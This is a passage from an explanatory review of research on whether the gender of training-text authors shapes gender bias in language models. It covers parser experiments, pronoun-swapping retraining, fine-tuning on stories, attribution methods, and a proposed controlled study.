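- In the British books that Argamon and colleagues analysed, women used "he" generically more often than men did, as a share of all their uses of the word.
- A 1987 study by Judy DeLoache, Deborah Cassidy and C. Jan Carpenter examined how mothers labelled picture-book characters of unstated gender. Its title, *The Three Bears Are All Boys*, conveys the main finding.
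- Casey, Novick and Lourenco (2021), in *Sixty years of gender representation in children's books*, found that male protagonists outnumbered female ones in 3,280 books published between 1960 and 2020, and that the balance varied with the author's gender.

The last result means that having more male authors in the training data could contribute to more mentions of men. But writers choose a heroine deliberately, and those who do may still use "he" for a frog mentioned in passing. Stereotypes are a separate issue, and those in men's and women's writing on Wattpad were nearly identical.

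The animal survey allows a rough calculation of how much authorship could matter. Of the respondents who identified as male or female, 58% were women. Among the characters with a gender, 75% were male. Suppose, as an extreme case, that men who gave the animal a gender always chose male. If men and women gave it a gender equally often, the percentage $w$ of women's choices that were male must satisfy

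$$0.42 \times 100 + 0.58w = 75, \qquad w \approx 57$$

If men wrote three quarters of a model's training text, and men and women wrote as they did in the survey, the share of male characters would be

$$0.75 \times 100 + 0.25 \times 57 \approx 89\%$$

The models' river stories reached 92%, which even the largest possible difference between men and women would not quite explain. A more plausible difference would explain very little of it. If men chose male 80% of the time and women 71%, the combined figure would be only 78%. These figures are only a guide, because the readers of a data-journalism site may not write like the people whose text trains models.

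Neither The Pudding nor Finkley and colleagues report pronoun choices separately for women and men. The survey recorded the stories and most respondents' genders, so its makers could easily make this comparison. Bailey and colleagues propose the equivalent test for embeddings, training one set on text by women and another on text by men to see whether "person" is closer to "man" than to "woman" in both.

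## What happens when the gender balance of training text is changed?

Experiments that change only the training text can isolate its effect, which audits of finished models can't separate from everything else the developers did. Models change, sometimes after very little training, when researchers alter how often the text mentions men and women, but changing whether men or women wrote the text has effects that are small or hard to attribute to gender.

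### Parsers trained on one gender's journalism

Garimella, Banea and colleagues (2019), in *Women's Syntactic Resilience and Men's Grammatical Luck*, came closest to changing only the writers' gender. They used Wall Street Journal articles from 1989 in which linguists had labelled the grammar of every sentence, and inferred each journalist's gender mainly from first names. The 886 usable articles came from 283 men and 96 women. All were news articles from one newspaper, so genre varied far less than it does on the web.

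The researchers trained two kinds of program. A tagger labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on. A parser works out how the words depend on one another, such as which noun is the subject of which verb. They trained each kind on women's sentences only, on men's sentences only, and on half of each, using the same number of sentences every time. The table gives the percentage of words that each program got right.

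| Test sentences | Tagger trained on women | Tagger trained on men | Tagger trained on both | Parser trained on women | Parser trained on men | Parser trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By women | 95.90 | 95.47 | 95.96 | 83.17 | 83.12 | 83.46 |
| By men | 95.03 | 96.08 | 95.47 | 81.15 | 83.21 | 82.53 |
| Half of each | 95.49 | 95.74 | 95.81 | 82.01 | 83.11 | 83.03 |

The parsing results are nearly the opposite of what the claim about men's writing would predict. Training only on men's sentences barely reduced accuracy on women's sentences, while training only on women's sentences reduced accuracy on men's by about two points. Garimella and colleagues concluded that women's grammar is more varied and "resilient", so programs trained on any of the three training sets handle it well. They wrote that men had "lucked out" because men wrote most of the articles, and that a more balanced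 collection might have made the programs worse at analysing men's sentences.

Much of the difference in tagging comes from proper nouns, such as the names of people and companies. In men's articles, the tagger trained on men's writing got 95.3% of proper nouns right, compared with 90.1% for the one trained on women's. In women's articles, the tagger trained on women's writing got 95.0% right, compared with 91.6% for the one trained on men's. If a tenth of the words were proper nouns, these differences would account for about half of the overall gap on men's articles and most of the gap on women's.

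The names in an article depend on which companies and people the journalist covers, so this part of the gap may have little to do with grammar. Garimella and colleagues report that men and women covered similar topics (a correlation of 0.85). But the researchers sorted the articles into only ten topics, and two reporters can both cover banking without writing about the same banks.

### An attempt to repeat the result

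*Is there Gender Bias in Dependency Parsing?* (Go and Falenska, 2024) reran the parsing experiments, but not the tagging ones, and could not reproduce the pattern. Go and Falenska rebuilt the parser because the original software was obsolete, and they trained each version six times to see how much the scores varied by chance, which the original study had not tested. This time, the parser trained on women's sentences did best on women's sentences, and the one trained on both did best on men's. The original pattern did not appear with German newspaper text or a second kind of parser either.

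Go and Falenska also found a flaw in how Garimella and colleagues balanced the data. The original collection had 19,400 sentences by men and 7,282 by women. Garimella and colleagues kept all the women's sentences and matched each to a man's sentence of similar length, starting with the longest. With so many men's sentences to choose from, this procedure favoured long ones. Men's sentences were 0.24 words shorter than women's on average before the balancing and 3.19 words longer after it. Long sentences are harder to parse, which explains why every parser in the rerun did worse on men's sentences than on women's.

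The rerun doesn't show that the author's gender had no effect. Let $s_{wm}$ be the score of a parser trained on women's sentences and tested on men's, and so on for the other pairings. The average advantage of training on the same gender as the test is

$$A = \frac{(s_{ww} - s_{mw}) + (s_{mm} - s_{wm})}{2}$$

The same-gender advantage is 1.1 percentage points in the original parsing results. In the rerun, it is 0.7 points in English, and 0.4 and 0.8 points for the two parsers in German. The advantage is small but appears every time, although many of the individual differences were not statistically significant.

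Sentence length alone could produce this advantage. Go and Falenska deliberately repeated the flawed balancing, so the parser trained on men's writing was trained on longer sentences, and it did relatively well on longer sentences. The advantage could also arise if some journalists appeared in both the training and test sets. Garimella and colleagues put each journalist's work in only one of the two sets, but Go and Falenska don't mention doing so.

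Even if gender explained the whole advantage in the English rerun, the difference would be only about one word in 150. Parsers trained only on men's sentences scored 84.58% on women's sentences, parsers trained only on women's scored 85.24%, and parsers trained on both scored 85.11%. Replacing half of the men's sentences with women's therefore closed about four fifths of the gap.

These parsers learned from about 7,000 sentences. If women wrote only a quarter of a language model's training text, it would still include billions of sentences by women, so the model seems unlikely to lack examples of their grammar. The experiment doesn't show whether the model would adopt men's opinions, because parsers don't express opinions.

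### Answers from AskMen and AskWomen

In *OpinionGPT*, Haller, Aynetdinov and Akbik (2023) studied opinions using Reddit forums where anyone may ask a question but only members of a certain group are supposed to answer. They took 20,000 pairs of a question and a popular answer from each of two forums, AskMen and AskWomen. They did the same for forums whose members shared a nationality, an age group or a political outlook, which gave 11 groups in all.

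They then trained an "adapter" for each group, which is a small set of numbers, or parameters, added to a model to change its behaviour while its original parameters stay fixed. They used the version of Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters. A user could put the same question to several adapters and compare the answers.

| Question | "Men" adapter | "Women" adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Favourite sport | Basketball | Football |
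| Favourite food | Cinnamon rolls | Tuna rolls |
| Is socialism a viable economic system? | Yes | Yes |
| Stricter immigration policies? | Yes | Yes |
| Stricter gun laws? | No | Yes |

The full answers about guns, which the table shortens, show how little this comparison can establish. The "men" adapter generated an argument for enforcing existing laws and against making outlaws of law-abiding people. The "women" adapter generated "Hell yeah!", in the voice of an Australian woman who was glad of her country's rules. Australians and Americans differ a great deal over guns, so nationality could explain the disagreement as well as gender could. Haller and colleagues cite this answer as an example of several group identities overlapping in the data.

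They also had the adapters complete the openings of Wikipedia sentences, and used a program to classify how favourably each completion presented its subject. The "women" adapter was favourable to women in 63% of completions and to men in 56%. For the "men" adapter, the figures were 56% and 51%. All 11 adapters were favourable to women more often than to men, so a model can favour women without having been tuned on women's answers.

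Haller and colleagues suggest that the women on these forums may simply write more politely, but that doesn't fit every result. On Islam, for example, the "women" adapter produced more positive completions than the "men" adapter (15% against 6%) but also more negative ones (19% against 14%), so the "women" adapter may just have been neutral less often.

The adapters differ in more than the gender of the people who wrote the answers. AskMen and AskWomen attract different questions and have different moderators and regular users. Haller and colleagues chose answers by votes, so they selected what was popular with each forum's users. As they point out, the German adapter represents Germans who post on one particular forum, and the same applies to the adapters for men and women.

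The prompt adds another difficulty because it names the forum. In both training and use, each question to the "women" adapter begins with a label that contains "AskWomen". Llama 2 had probably learned something about such forums, and about women, before this extra training, so some of the contrast could come from the label. Researchers could check this by giving the same label to the model without an adapter, or by swapping the labels on the two sets of answers. A better way to isolate the author's gender would be to train one adapter on men's replies and another on women's replies to the same questions in the same forum.

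### Turning "he" into "she"

Researchers can change whom a text mentions much more easily than who wrote it, because they can edit the words. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, made such an edit to the training text of a family of models built for research on training. They had saved copies of each model throughout its pretraining on 300 billion tokens and recorded the exact order of the text. This let them go back to a late copy and repeat the rest of the training, changing only masculine pronouns to feminine ones.

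They applied the change to the last 21 billion tokens (7%) of training for models with 70 million, 410 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, they also tried it on the last 63 billion tokens (21%). They compared each altered model with its original version on two tests of gender stereotypes.

The first, WinoBias, uses sentences about people in two occupations. For example, a mover greets a librarian and asks where the books are, and the model has to choose "him" or "her" to replace "the librarian". A score of 1 means the model always chose the stereotypical pronoun, and 0.5 means no bias. The score fell in every altered model. The largest model went from favouring stereotypical answers to favouring the opposite ones.

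The second test, CrowS-Pairs, measures how often a model assigns a higher probability to the more stereotyped of two versions of a sentence. Models of every size also did this less often after the change, and the drop was clearest in the larger models, which had started out more biased. The scores fluctuated a lot during training, and Biderman and colleagues leave open whether the model's bias or the test itself was unstable. The altered models did almost as well as the originals on a general test of word prediction, so the lower scores don't simply reflect damage to the models.

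This is strong evidence that the words in the training text affect the stereotypes in a model. But the edit removed "he" altogether instead of balancing the text, so the models may partly have learned to prefer feminine pronouns everywhere. If half of the stereotypical answers in WinoBias were "her", a model that always chose "her" would score 0.5 and appear unbiased. Such a preference can't explain why the largest model favoured anti-stereotypical answers, unless "him" was the stereotypical answer to more than half of the questions.

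Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) changed pronouns more selectively in *Rewriting History*. They repeated short stretches near the beginning of pretraining for the 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2, an earlier generation of the Olmo models. They first found occupations for which the model showed a gender stereotype, then changed the pronouns only in documents that mentioned those occupations. They made the pronouns feminine for stereotypically male jobs and, in a separate experiment, masculine for stereotypically female ones.

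Their version of WinoBias also worked differently. The model read a sentence such as "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design", and had to identify which person "she" referred to. Nadkarni and colleagues measured how much more accurate the model was when the pronoun fitted the stereotype than when it didn't. A general preference for "she" would not be enough to do well, because the model had to choose an occupation.

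The bias fell in both models and for both groups of occupations. Since changing pronouns in either direction reduced the corresponding stereotype, a blanket shift towards feminine words can't be the whole explanation. Nadkarni and colleagues also repeated every run three times, including runs on the unaltered text. The repeats were useful because even the same text in the same order gave slightly different models, which they attribute to the way training is spread across many chips.

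The pronoun experiments show that changing the text can change the stereotype a model learns, even if the author stays the same. If a program changes every "he" to "she" in a man's article about a male engineer, the model learns a different association from it. The effect of adding women authors on these associations would therefore depend on whether women write about different people or describe them differently. On Wattpad, men and women linked almost the same words to male and female characters.

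### How much text about women does it take?

A model can also change after far less training than this. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Measure Gender Representation Bias*, Derner, Sansalvador de la Fuente and colleagues (2024) measured how often collections of text mention men and women, then trained models on text with a different balance.

They counted nouns and pronouns that referred to people in Spanish and Valencian, two languages in which nouns have a grammatical gender. GPT-4 Turbo did the counting. Its F1 score against the researchers' own labels was about 90 in Spanish and 84 in Valencian. Masculine words outnumbered feminine ones in every sample:

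| Text | Masculine words for each feminine word |
|---|---|
| Spanish: European Parliament | 3.9 to 4.0 |
| Spanish: web pages | 4.0 to 4.5 |
| Spanish: Global Voices news | 4.4 to 4.5 |
| Spanish: other news | 5.2 to 6.0 |
| Valencian: university bulletin | 2.2 to 2.9 |
| Valencian: government bulletins | 2.4 to 2.7 |
| Valencian: regional parliament | 2.0 to 2.4 |

Spanish, like French, can use masculine forms for mixed groups, and Derner and colleagues count a phrase such as *los profesores* (teachers) as masculine even when the group includes women. They defend this on the grounds that naming both groups, as in *profesores y profesoras*, is now preferred. This is a reasonable way to measure how visible women are in the language, but these ratios don't mean that the texts mention four or five men for every woman.

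For example, each Spanish sentence in the collection of web pages has an English counterpart with the same meaning. In the English sentences, words such as "he" and "man" were only 1.07 times as common as words such as "she" and "woman". Derner and colleagues used a much cruder method for English, with a short list of words that matched only about 30 times in each sample, so the Spanish and English figures aren't directly comparable. Since both versions describe the same people, much of the difference probably comes from grammar and the method of counting.

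For the training experiment, GPT-4o wrote stories that were entirely about men or entirely about women. From these stories, Derner and colleagues made three sets of 5,000 sentences in each language: one about men, one about women and one split equally between the two. They gave three base models fewer than 20 further training steps on each set. The models then continued ten story openings, set in places such as a senior management meeting, a research laboratory and a hair salon. The table shows the number of masculine words for each feminine word in the models' stories.

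| Language and model | Before | After stories about men | After balanced stories | After stories about women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish, Llama 3.1 8B | 3.38 | 3.89 | 2.08 | 1.14 |
| Spanish, Qwen2.5 7B | 2.81 | 3.77 | 1.90 | 1.14 |
| Spanish, Llama 3.2 3B | 3.03 | 4.65 | 1.95 | 1.06 |
| Valencian, Llama 3.1 8B | 3.21 | 6.63 | 2.82 | 0.98 |
| Valencian, Qwen2.5 7B | 3.47 | 4.52 | 2.06 | 1.09 |
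| Valencian, Llama 3.2 3B | 3.77 | 5.90 | 2.04 | 1.10 |
| English, Llama 3.1 8B | 1.98 | 2.31 | 1.70 | 1.00 |
| English, Qwen2.5 7B | 1.49 | 1.74 | 1.32 | 1.12 |
| English, Llama 3.2 3B | 1.73 | 1.90 | 1.61 | 1.01 |

All nine comparisons showed a shift in the expected direction. The same program wrote all the stories, so the experiment changed only the people mentioned. That change alone took Llama's Valencian stories from nearly seven masculine words for each feminine one to equal numbers.

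The balanced stories did not produce balanced output. Equal numbers appeared only after training on text that was skewed about 100 to 1 towards women. Derner and colleagues call this surprising, but simple averaging roughly explains it. Suppose that a share $\lambda$ of the model's new behaviour comes from the new stories and the rest from its earlier training. The masculine share of its words is then

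$$p_{\text{after}} = (1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{before}} + \lambda\,p_{\text{stories}}$$

In Spanish, the masculine share of Llama 3.1 8B's words fell from 77% to 68% after training on the balanced stories and to 53% after training on the stories about women, which gives a $\lambda$ of about 0.35 and 0.31 respectively. In both cases the model moved about a third of the way towards the gender balance of the new text. The stories about women contained almost no men, so moving a third of the way happened to bring the model near parity, and more training on them would probably have taken it past parity. The formula fits some other results less well, especially in Valencian.

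Balancing the number of masculine and feminine words also doesn't ensure that men and women get similar roles. A story can have equal numbers of men and women and still make all the managers men. Derner and colleagues counted the masculine and feminine words in the stories but did not measure what the characters did.

### From small experiments to large assistants

None of these experiments pretrained separate language models on men's and women's writing in the same genre and compared them. Garimella and colleagues held genre roughly constant but trained taggers and parsers rather than language models. Haller and colleagues trained a language model on answers from forums for men and for women, but the forums differed in other ways. The pronoun and story experiments didn't change the authors' gender.

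A method from another part of Nadkarni and colleagues' study, on how models learn facts, could fill this gap. They replaced whole documents in a stretch of pretraining and reran that stretch. Researchers could replace men's news articles with women's articles of similar length on the same subjects, and compare the result with repeated runs on the original text. Nadkarni and colleagues warn that replacing whole documents also changes word frequencies and subject matter, so researchers would have to match the articles carefully. Comparing a model trained on text that is a quarter by women with one trained on text that is half by women would be more informative than comparing none with all, since no developer is choosing between those extremes.

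Most of the existing experiments made far more extreme changes than that. The British books that Argamon and colleagues studied give a rough idea of the difference. Per 10,000 words of non-fiction, men used forms of "she" 19 times and forms of "he" 96 times, while women used them 54 and 91 times. If women wrote a quarter of such text, the feminine share of these pronouns would be

$$\frac{0.25 \times 54 + 0.75 \times 19}{0.25 \times 145 + 0.75 \times 115} \approx 23\%$$

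If women wrote half, it would be about 28%. In the altered part of Pythia's training, it was close to 100%.

Averaged over all of pretraining, however, the two changes are about the same size. If 23% of these pronouns in Pythia's text had originally been feminine, making all of them feminine in the last 7% of the text would have raised the overall share by $0.07 \times 77 \approx 5$ points. Raising women's share of the authors from a quarter to a half has about the same effect.

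The two changes may not affect a model equally, because they came at different points in training. Pythia's altered text came at the end, so no later text diluted its effect. But the model was learning more slowly by then, so each batch of text changed it less than an earlier batch would have. Nadkarni and colleagues altered text near the beginning and tested the model immediately, so their result doesn't show how much of the effect would have survived the rest of pretraining. Researchers would need to spread a small change over a whole training run to find out what a lasting imbalance does.

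The effect of a model's size is also unclear. In the Pythia experiment, the pronoun change had a larger effect on larger models. Nadkarni and colleagues found a larger reduction in their smaller model, but they altered 500 training steps for that model and only 150 for the larger one. The largest model in any of these experiments had 13 billion parameters. Leading assistants are probably much larger, so neither trend necessarily holds for them.

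The pronoun experiments tested base models, but most people use instruction-tuned ones. If fewer than 20 steps on 5,000 sentences can bring a model's stories close to gender parity, post-training could easily hide an imbalance from pretraining, or create one that wasn't there. A developer could therefore probably get an assistant to include more women in its stories without changing who wrote the pretraining text.

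## Why is it hard to trace a gendered pattern to the authors of the data?

Researchers rarely know who wrote the training text, and no study has traced the effect of authors' gender from that text to a chatbot's answer. Most studies cover one or two stages in between, so researchers have to assume the rest. Different causes can also produce the same gendered answer.

### From author to answer

Suppose an assistant writes a story about a surgeon and makes the surgeon a man. The developers' choice of sources, the filters, pretraining, post-training and the user's prompt all come between the people who wrote the training data and the word "he" in the story.

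Any of these stages could have produced the "he". Men may have written most of the text about surgeons and described other men. Women may have described male surgeons too, because most of the surgeons they met were men. A filter may have kept medical journals and removed patients' blogs. The people who rated answers may have preferred stories about men, or something in the prompt may have made "he" more likely.

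Each way of studying the problem covers part of the chain:

| Study design | What researchers observe or change | What they still don't know |
|---|---|---|
| Audit of a finished assistant | The prompt and the answer | What happened at every earlier stage |
| Comparison of training text with a model's answers | Whom the text mentions, and the answers | Who wrote the text |
| Comparison of a base model with its instruction-tuned version | What changed in post-training | Which feature of the pretraining text mattered |
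| Retraining after editing pronouns | Whom the text mentions | Whether different authors would have the same effect |
| Retraining on men's or women's text | Who wrote the text | Whether genre, topic or forum caused the difference |

Only the last design changes the authors, and the few existing examples are small or compare forums that differ in other ways.

### Guessing gender from names

Most web text has no stated author, so a researcher who wants to compare men's and women's documents has to guess the writer's gender, usually from first names. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, used a program called gender-guesser to find gendered names in image captions. Its list of over 40,000 names covers most first names in Europe, but only some countries elsewhere. Seshadri and colleagues warn that the program probably works less well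 on non-Western names.

The same name can also be masculine in one country and feminine in another, as Andrea is in Italy and Germany. A program that sorts names into masculine and feminine either leaves out non-binary writers or counts them as men or women. Its error rate on web text therefore depends on whose names are in the sample, and it can't classify a page that has no name.

Labelling gender is error-prone even for fictional characters. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) had a program infer the gender of characters in 9,600 stories, having specified the characters' genders in advance. It chose the wrong gender in 5.5% of the stories and neither gender in another 4.0%. Authors are harder to label because many of these stories contained words like "she", while a text usually contains much weaker clues to its author's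 gender.

Mistakes like these usually make men's and women's writing look more alike than they are, because some men's texts end up among the women's and vice versa. Let $a$ be the share of the texts labelled as women's that men wrote, and $b$ the share of the texts labelled as men's that women wrote. If the mistakes have nothing to do with how people write, then

$$\text{measured difference} = (1 - a - b) \times \text{true difference}$$

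Suppose women wrote 250 of 1,000 texts, and the program mislabels 10% of each gender's texts. It labels 300 texts as women's, but men wrote 75 of them, so $a$ is 25%. It labels 700 as men's, but women wrote 25 of them, so $b$ is about 3.6%. The measured difference is then only about 71% of the true one, mainly because men's mislabelled texts make up so much of the sample labelled as women's.

The effect is less predictable when the errors are not random. If a program often mistakes Chinese women for men, a difference between countries could look like a difference between genders, or cancel one out.

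### Comparing training text with a model's answers

Researchers can check whether a model's answers match its training text without considering who wrote that text. Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) did this in *How far can bias go?* with OLMo 7B, an early Olmo model, and Dolma, the collection of about three trillion tokens that supplied its pretraining text. For each of 220 occupations, they retrieved a sample of 100,000 documents and looked for sentences that contained both the occupation and a gendered word such as "she" or "husband". Words for women outnumbered words for men for only 28 of the occupations.

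They then had three versions of the model write about people in each occupation, and calculated

$$\text{average over occupations of } \left(\text{women's share in answers} - \text{women's share in Dolma}\right)$$

Women's share of the base model's answers was 8.5 percentage points lower than in Dolma, so the model appeared to amplify an existing shortage of women. Their share was 10.5 points higher than in Dolma after fine-tuning on example instructions, and 27.1 points higher in the final assistant. The final assistant raised women's share by 52 points in the life and social sciences but by only 10 in construction, so the jobs kept much of their stereotyped order.

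The base model's 8.5 points may not be real amplification, partly because the sentences in Dolma and the model's answers are different kinds of text. "The carpenter's wife smiled" counts as a link between carpenters and women, although it implies nothing about women who are carpenters. If the model's answers are mostly about the carpenter, they will contain fewer such sentences, and women's share will be lower than in Dolma even if the model portrays carpenters as women exactly as often as Dolma does.

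Seshadri and colleagues discovered a similar mismatch in Stable Diffusion, a program that generates images from descriptions. They compared its pictures of people in 62 occupations with the captioned images it had learned from. For each occupation, with $G$ as the percentage of women in the generated images and $T$ as the percentage in the training images, they measured amplification as

$$A = |G - 50| - |T - 50|$$

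On average, the generated images were 12.57 points further from an even gender balance than the training images. But the prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer", did not include gender, while more than half of the training captions did. People also mention gender more often when it is unexpected. For example, captions identified 68% of the female mechanics as women but only 30% of the male mechanics as men.

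Suppose women were a quarter of the mechanics in the training images. Their share of the mechanics whose captions left gender out would be

$$\frac{0.25 \times 0.32}{0.25 \times 0.32 + 0.75 \times 0.70} \approx 13\%$$

A model that reproduced its training data perfectly would therefore draw women 13% of the time when the prompt didn't specify gender. Anyone who compared that with the overall figure of 25% would conclude that the model had amplified the bias.

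When Seshadri and colleagues used only captions that left gender out and resembled the prompts, the apparent amplification fell to 4.35 points. When they used the training captions as prompts, it fell to 0.68. That last figure is slightly too low, because many of those captions state the gender and the program then draws it. For captions that don't state it, the figure was 2.05.

Writers of ordinary text probably do the same thing, specifying "a female surgeon" more often than "a male surgeon". The prompts given to the base model in the OLMo study, such as "The surgeon works", also left gender out. Thaler and colleagues report that prompt type and randomness together explained less than 3% of the variation in women's share. But all their prompts had this mismatch with the training text, so comparing them can't measure how much the mismatch matters.

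### A preference for "he" in neutral sentences

Counting the gendered words near an occupation also misses associations in other text. In *Are Models Biased on Text without Gender-Related Language?*, Belem, Seshadri and colleagues (2024) tested 28 models on pairs of sentences that differed only in a pronoun and contained no other word strongly linked to either gender. They counted a model as neutral on a pair if neither sentence was more than 1.65 times as probable as the other, and the models were neutral on only 9 to 41% of pairs. Given "We appreciate that he's here" and "We appreciate that she's here", 22 of the 28 models preferred the masculine version.

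Belem and colleagues argue that a model trained to reproduce its data should have no preference in such sentences, so the source of the bias is unclear. But there is a simple explanation in how they chose the words. For each word $w$, they counted how often it appeared near "she" and "he" in the Pile, a large public collection of training text, and calculated

$$\delta(w) = \log\frac{P(w,\text{she})}{P(w)\,P(\text{she})} - \log\frac{P(w,\text{he})}{P(w)\,P(\text{he})} = \log\frac{P(\text{she}\mid w)}{P(\text{he}\mid w)} - \log\frac{P(\text{she})}{P(\text{he})}$$

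The last term subtracts the overall imbalance between the two pronouns. A word with a score of zero therefore appears near "she" and "he" in the same ratio as the two pronouns have in the whole collection. If "he" were twice as common as "she" overall, it would also be about twice as common near every "neutral" word. A model that had learned these proportions exactly would prefer "he" by about two to one and fail the test.

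This fits the models' consistent preference for the masculine versions of sentences that Belem and colleagues adapted from two tests of occupational stereotypes. It doesn't explain preferences for "she" in other sentences, where several weak associations might add up. In both cases, the calculation uses only the words in the text, so the preference for "he" would be the same whether men or women had written them.

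### Can software find the responsible documents?

Another approach is to start from an answer and search for the training documents that made it more likely. *Influence functions* estimate how a model's prediction would change if one document had counted for less in training. For a training document $z$ and a test sentence $z'$, the standard formula is

$$I(z, z') = \nabla L(z')^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

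$L$ is the model's prediction error, and each $\nabla L$ describes how small changes to the model's parameters would affect the error on that text. $H$ corrects for some parameters mattering more than others. The score is high when training on $z$ would also improve the prediction of $z'$.

Researchers do not appear to have used this method to study authors' gender, and a recent test suggests they should be cautious if they do. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) removed every sentence they could find with a certain grammatical construction, retrained the model, and checked that it did worse on that construction. They then tested whether influence functions, applied to the original model, would pick out the removed sentences.

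One construction was the agreement in "The boy hurt himself", where "herself" would be wrong. For the largest model, at most 30% of the ten top-ranked sentences contained the construction, while a simple keyword search found it every time. Many of the others were still relevant, such as sentences like "The boy hurt his knee". For facts, at most 35% of the top ten mentioned both halves of the fact, such as Paris and France.

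The influence of authors' gender would be even harder to trace. A grammatical construction is visible in a single sentence, but a male way of seeing the world, if one exists, would be spread thinly over millions of documents. Sindlinger and colleagues note that influence functions can miss the combined effect of a group of documents. Researchers would also need to know who wrote the top-ranked documents, which is difficult when authorship isn't recorded.

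Several other methods attribute an answer to training data, and their results don't always agree. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports the claim they want to make.

Experiments also show that searching the training data for documents that state a fact can miss much of what teaches it to a model. Nadkarni and colleagues took a stretch of training, replaced the documents that mentioned both halves of certain facts (for the capital of France, these would be Paris and France), and retrained the models. The retrained models still scored 31 to 67 percentage points higher on those facts than they would have by always guessing the most common answer. Similarly, the documents that mention women surgeons may not fully account for what a model learns about them.

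### What can a base model reveal?

If a pattern appears only after post-training, the people who wrote the pretraining text are probably not its direct cause. Gadhia and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 after pretraining and after each of three post-training stages. They had it write about workers in 15 occupations, and their prompts didn't specify the workers' gender. The odds of a female character were 2.31 times the base model's after the first stage, 2.77 times after the second and 3.14 times after the third.

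They also checked whether the text used in the first stage could explain the change. Words for women were only 7.7% more common than words for men, or about 52% of the gendered words. When the text mentioned one of the 15 occupations, it usually associated the job with men. The mix of people mentioned in the text therefore does not explain why the model wrote about more women. The developers' data also doesn't identify the people behind the examples, and other models generated some of them.

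Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, seem to have found the opposite. They tested over 780 copies of models saved at different points in training and concluded that social biases emerge early in pretraining and that post-training mostly preserves them. In the smallest OLMo 2 model, most of the bias appeared in the first 7% of pretraining. They also copied internal activity between base models and their post-trained versions, and found it supported stereotyped preferences about equally well in both.

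The two findings are compatible because Gadhia and colleagues measured how many women a model writes about, while Yahia and colleagues measured which gender it associates with which traits and jobs. If post-training multiplies the odds of a female character by 3.14 in every occupation, a job that was 50% female becomes 76% female, and a job that was 2% female becomes 6% female. Both jobs now have more women, but the second is still overwhelmingly male.

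Finding a gendered pattern in the base model rules out post-training as its original cause, but it doesn't show that the authors' gender produced it. The pattern could also come from whom the text mentions, which genres the developers chose or what the filters removed. A pattern that appears only after post-training may still have originated in the base model, because post-training can bring out something the model had learned but rarely showed.

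The comparison between base models and assistants is also imperfect. Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so Gadhia and colleagues and Thaler and colleagues both gave them unfinished sentences but gave the assistants requests. Some of the measured change may therefore come from the difference in prompts. Base models can also have seen instructions in training, since one version of Dolma includes Flan, a collection of written tasks with answers.

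The choice of prompt may explain why the two studies disagree about base models. The older OLMo wrote about fewer women than its training data would suggest. In nearly all of the 84 occupations examined, however, Olmo 3's base model made characters female more often than American labour statistics would suggest. The studies differ in their models, training data and prompts, and neither can separate these explanations.

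### Do tests of bias agree with one another?

An experiment on authorship needs a reliable way to measure its result. Thaler and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Seraphina Goldfarb-Tarrant and others, *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, as evidence that associations inside a model may not match its behaviour in practical tasks. If two measures of bias are barely correlated, a change in training data could reduce one and leave the other unchanged, and a researcher who tried both could report whichever result fitted the theory.

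Some tests have more basic problems. Yahia and colleagues used CrowS-Pairs, the test of stereotyped sentence pairs from the Pythia pronoun experiment, on which a score of 50% is supposed to mean no bias. But Pythia's 1-billion-parameter model scored 57.8% on the gender questions before any training, when its parameters were still random, and 58.4% after training. The first score can't reflect anyone's writing, so a score of 58% on this test is very weak evidence that a model learned a stereotype from its data.

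Chance also affects the scores. Training starts from random numbers and goes through the text in a random order, both of which depend on a number called the seed. Yahia and colleagues compared ten models that differed only in their seeds, and 25 that differed in their training data. The table includes StereoSet, a second test of the same general kind.

| Gender score | Lowest and highest of ten seeds | Lowest and highest of 25 data mixtures |
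|---|---|---|
| CrowS-Pairs | 56.9% to 61.3% | 55.0% to 66.6% |
| StereoSet | 62.8% to 67.5% | 64.3% to 69.8% |

On StereoSet, scores varied almost as much between random seeds as between completely different collections of text. The comparison is approximate because the two sets of models differed in size and amount of training, but it suggests that one model per collection is not enough to isolate the effect of the text.

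For example, removing Reddit from Dolma moved the gender scores closer to 50% on both tests. Most of Reddit's users have been men, but this result doesn't establish that men's writing causes stereotypes. Yahia and colleagues trained one model on each version of the data, so the change could be chance. Removing Reddit also removes much informal conversation, whoever wrote it.

### An experiment that could settle the question

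To isolate the effect of authors' gender, researchers would need to train models on three collections of text, one by men, one by women and one split equally between them. They should use authors who have stated their own gender rather than guess from names. The collections should match in genre, topic, date, how often they mention women, and document and sentence length, since unequal sentence lengths confounded the results of the newspaper parsing experiments.

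Suitable text exists for at least one genre. In the Wattpad stories that Fast and colleagues analysed, women wrote roughly 650 million words and men slightly more, counting only authors of known gender and assuming their stories were of average length. Matching the stories would leave less text, but Sindlinger and colleagues trained models on as few as 68 million tokens. Models trained on so little text can learn grammar and style, but they would probably be too weak for a test of moral judgements, which would need far more text by authors of known gender.

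Researchers should train several models with different seeds on each collection. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between seeds, the number of models needed per collection to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $\Delta$ is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

The StereoSet gender scores of the ten models above had a standard deviation of 1.36 points. Detecting a two-point difference between collections would take about eight models per collection, and detecting a one-point difference would take about 30.

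Including the extreme cases makes an effect easier to detect, although no developer would train only on men's or only on women's writing. If the effect is proportional to women's share of the text, raising that share from a quarter to a half has only a quarter of the effect of raising it from zero to 100%. A four-point difference between the extremes would shrink to one point. The mixed collection would test whether the effect is proportional, because its models should then score halfway between the other two groups.

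A further control would be to randomly split the men's writing in half and train a model on each half. Any two collections of text differ somewhat, so a gap between models trained on men's and women's writing should count as evidence of a gendered pattern only if it is clearly larger than the gap between these two models.

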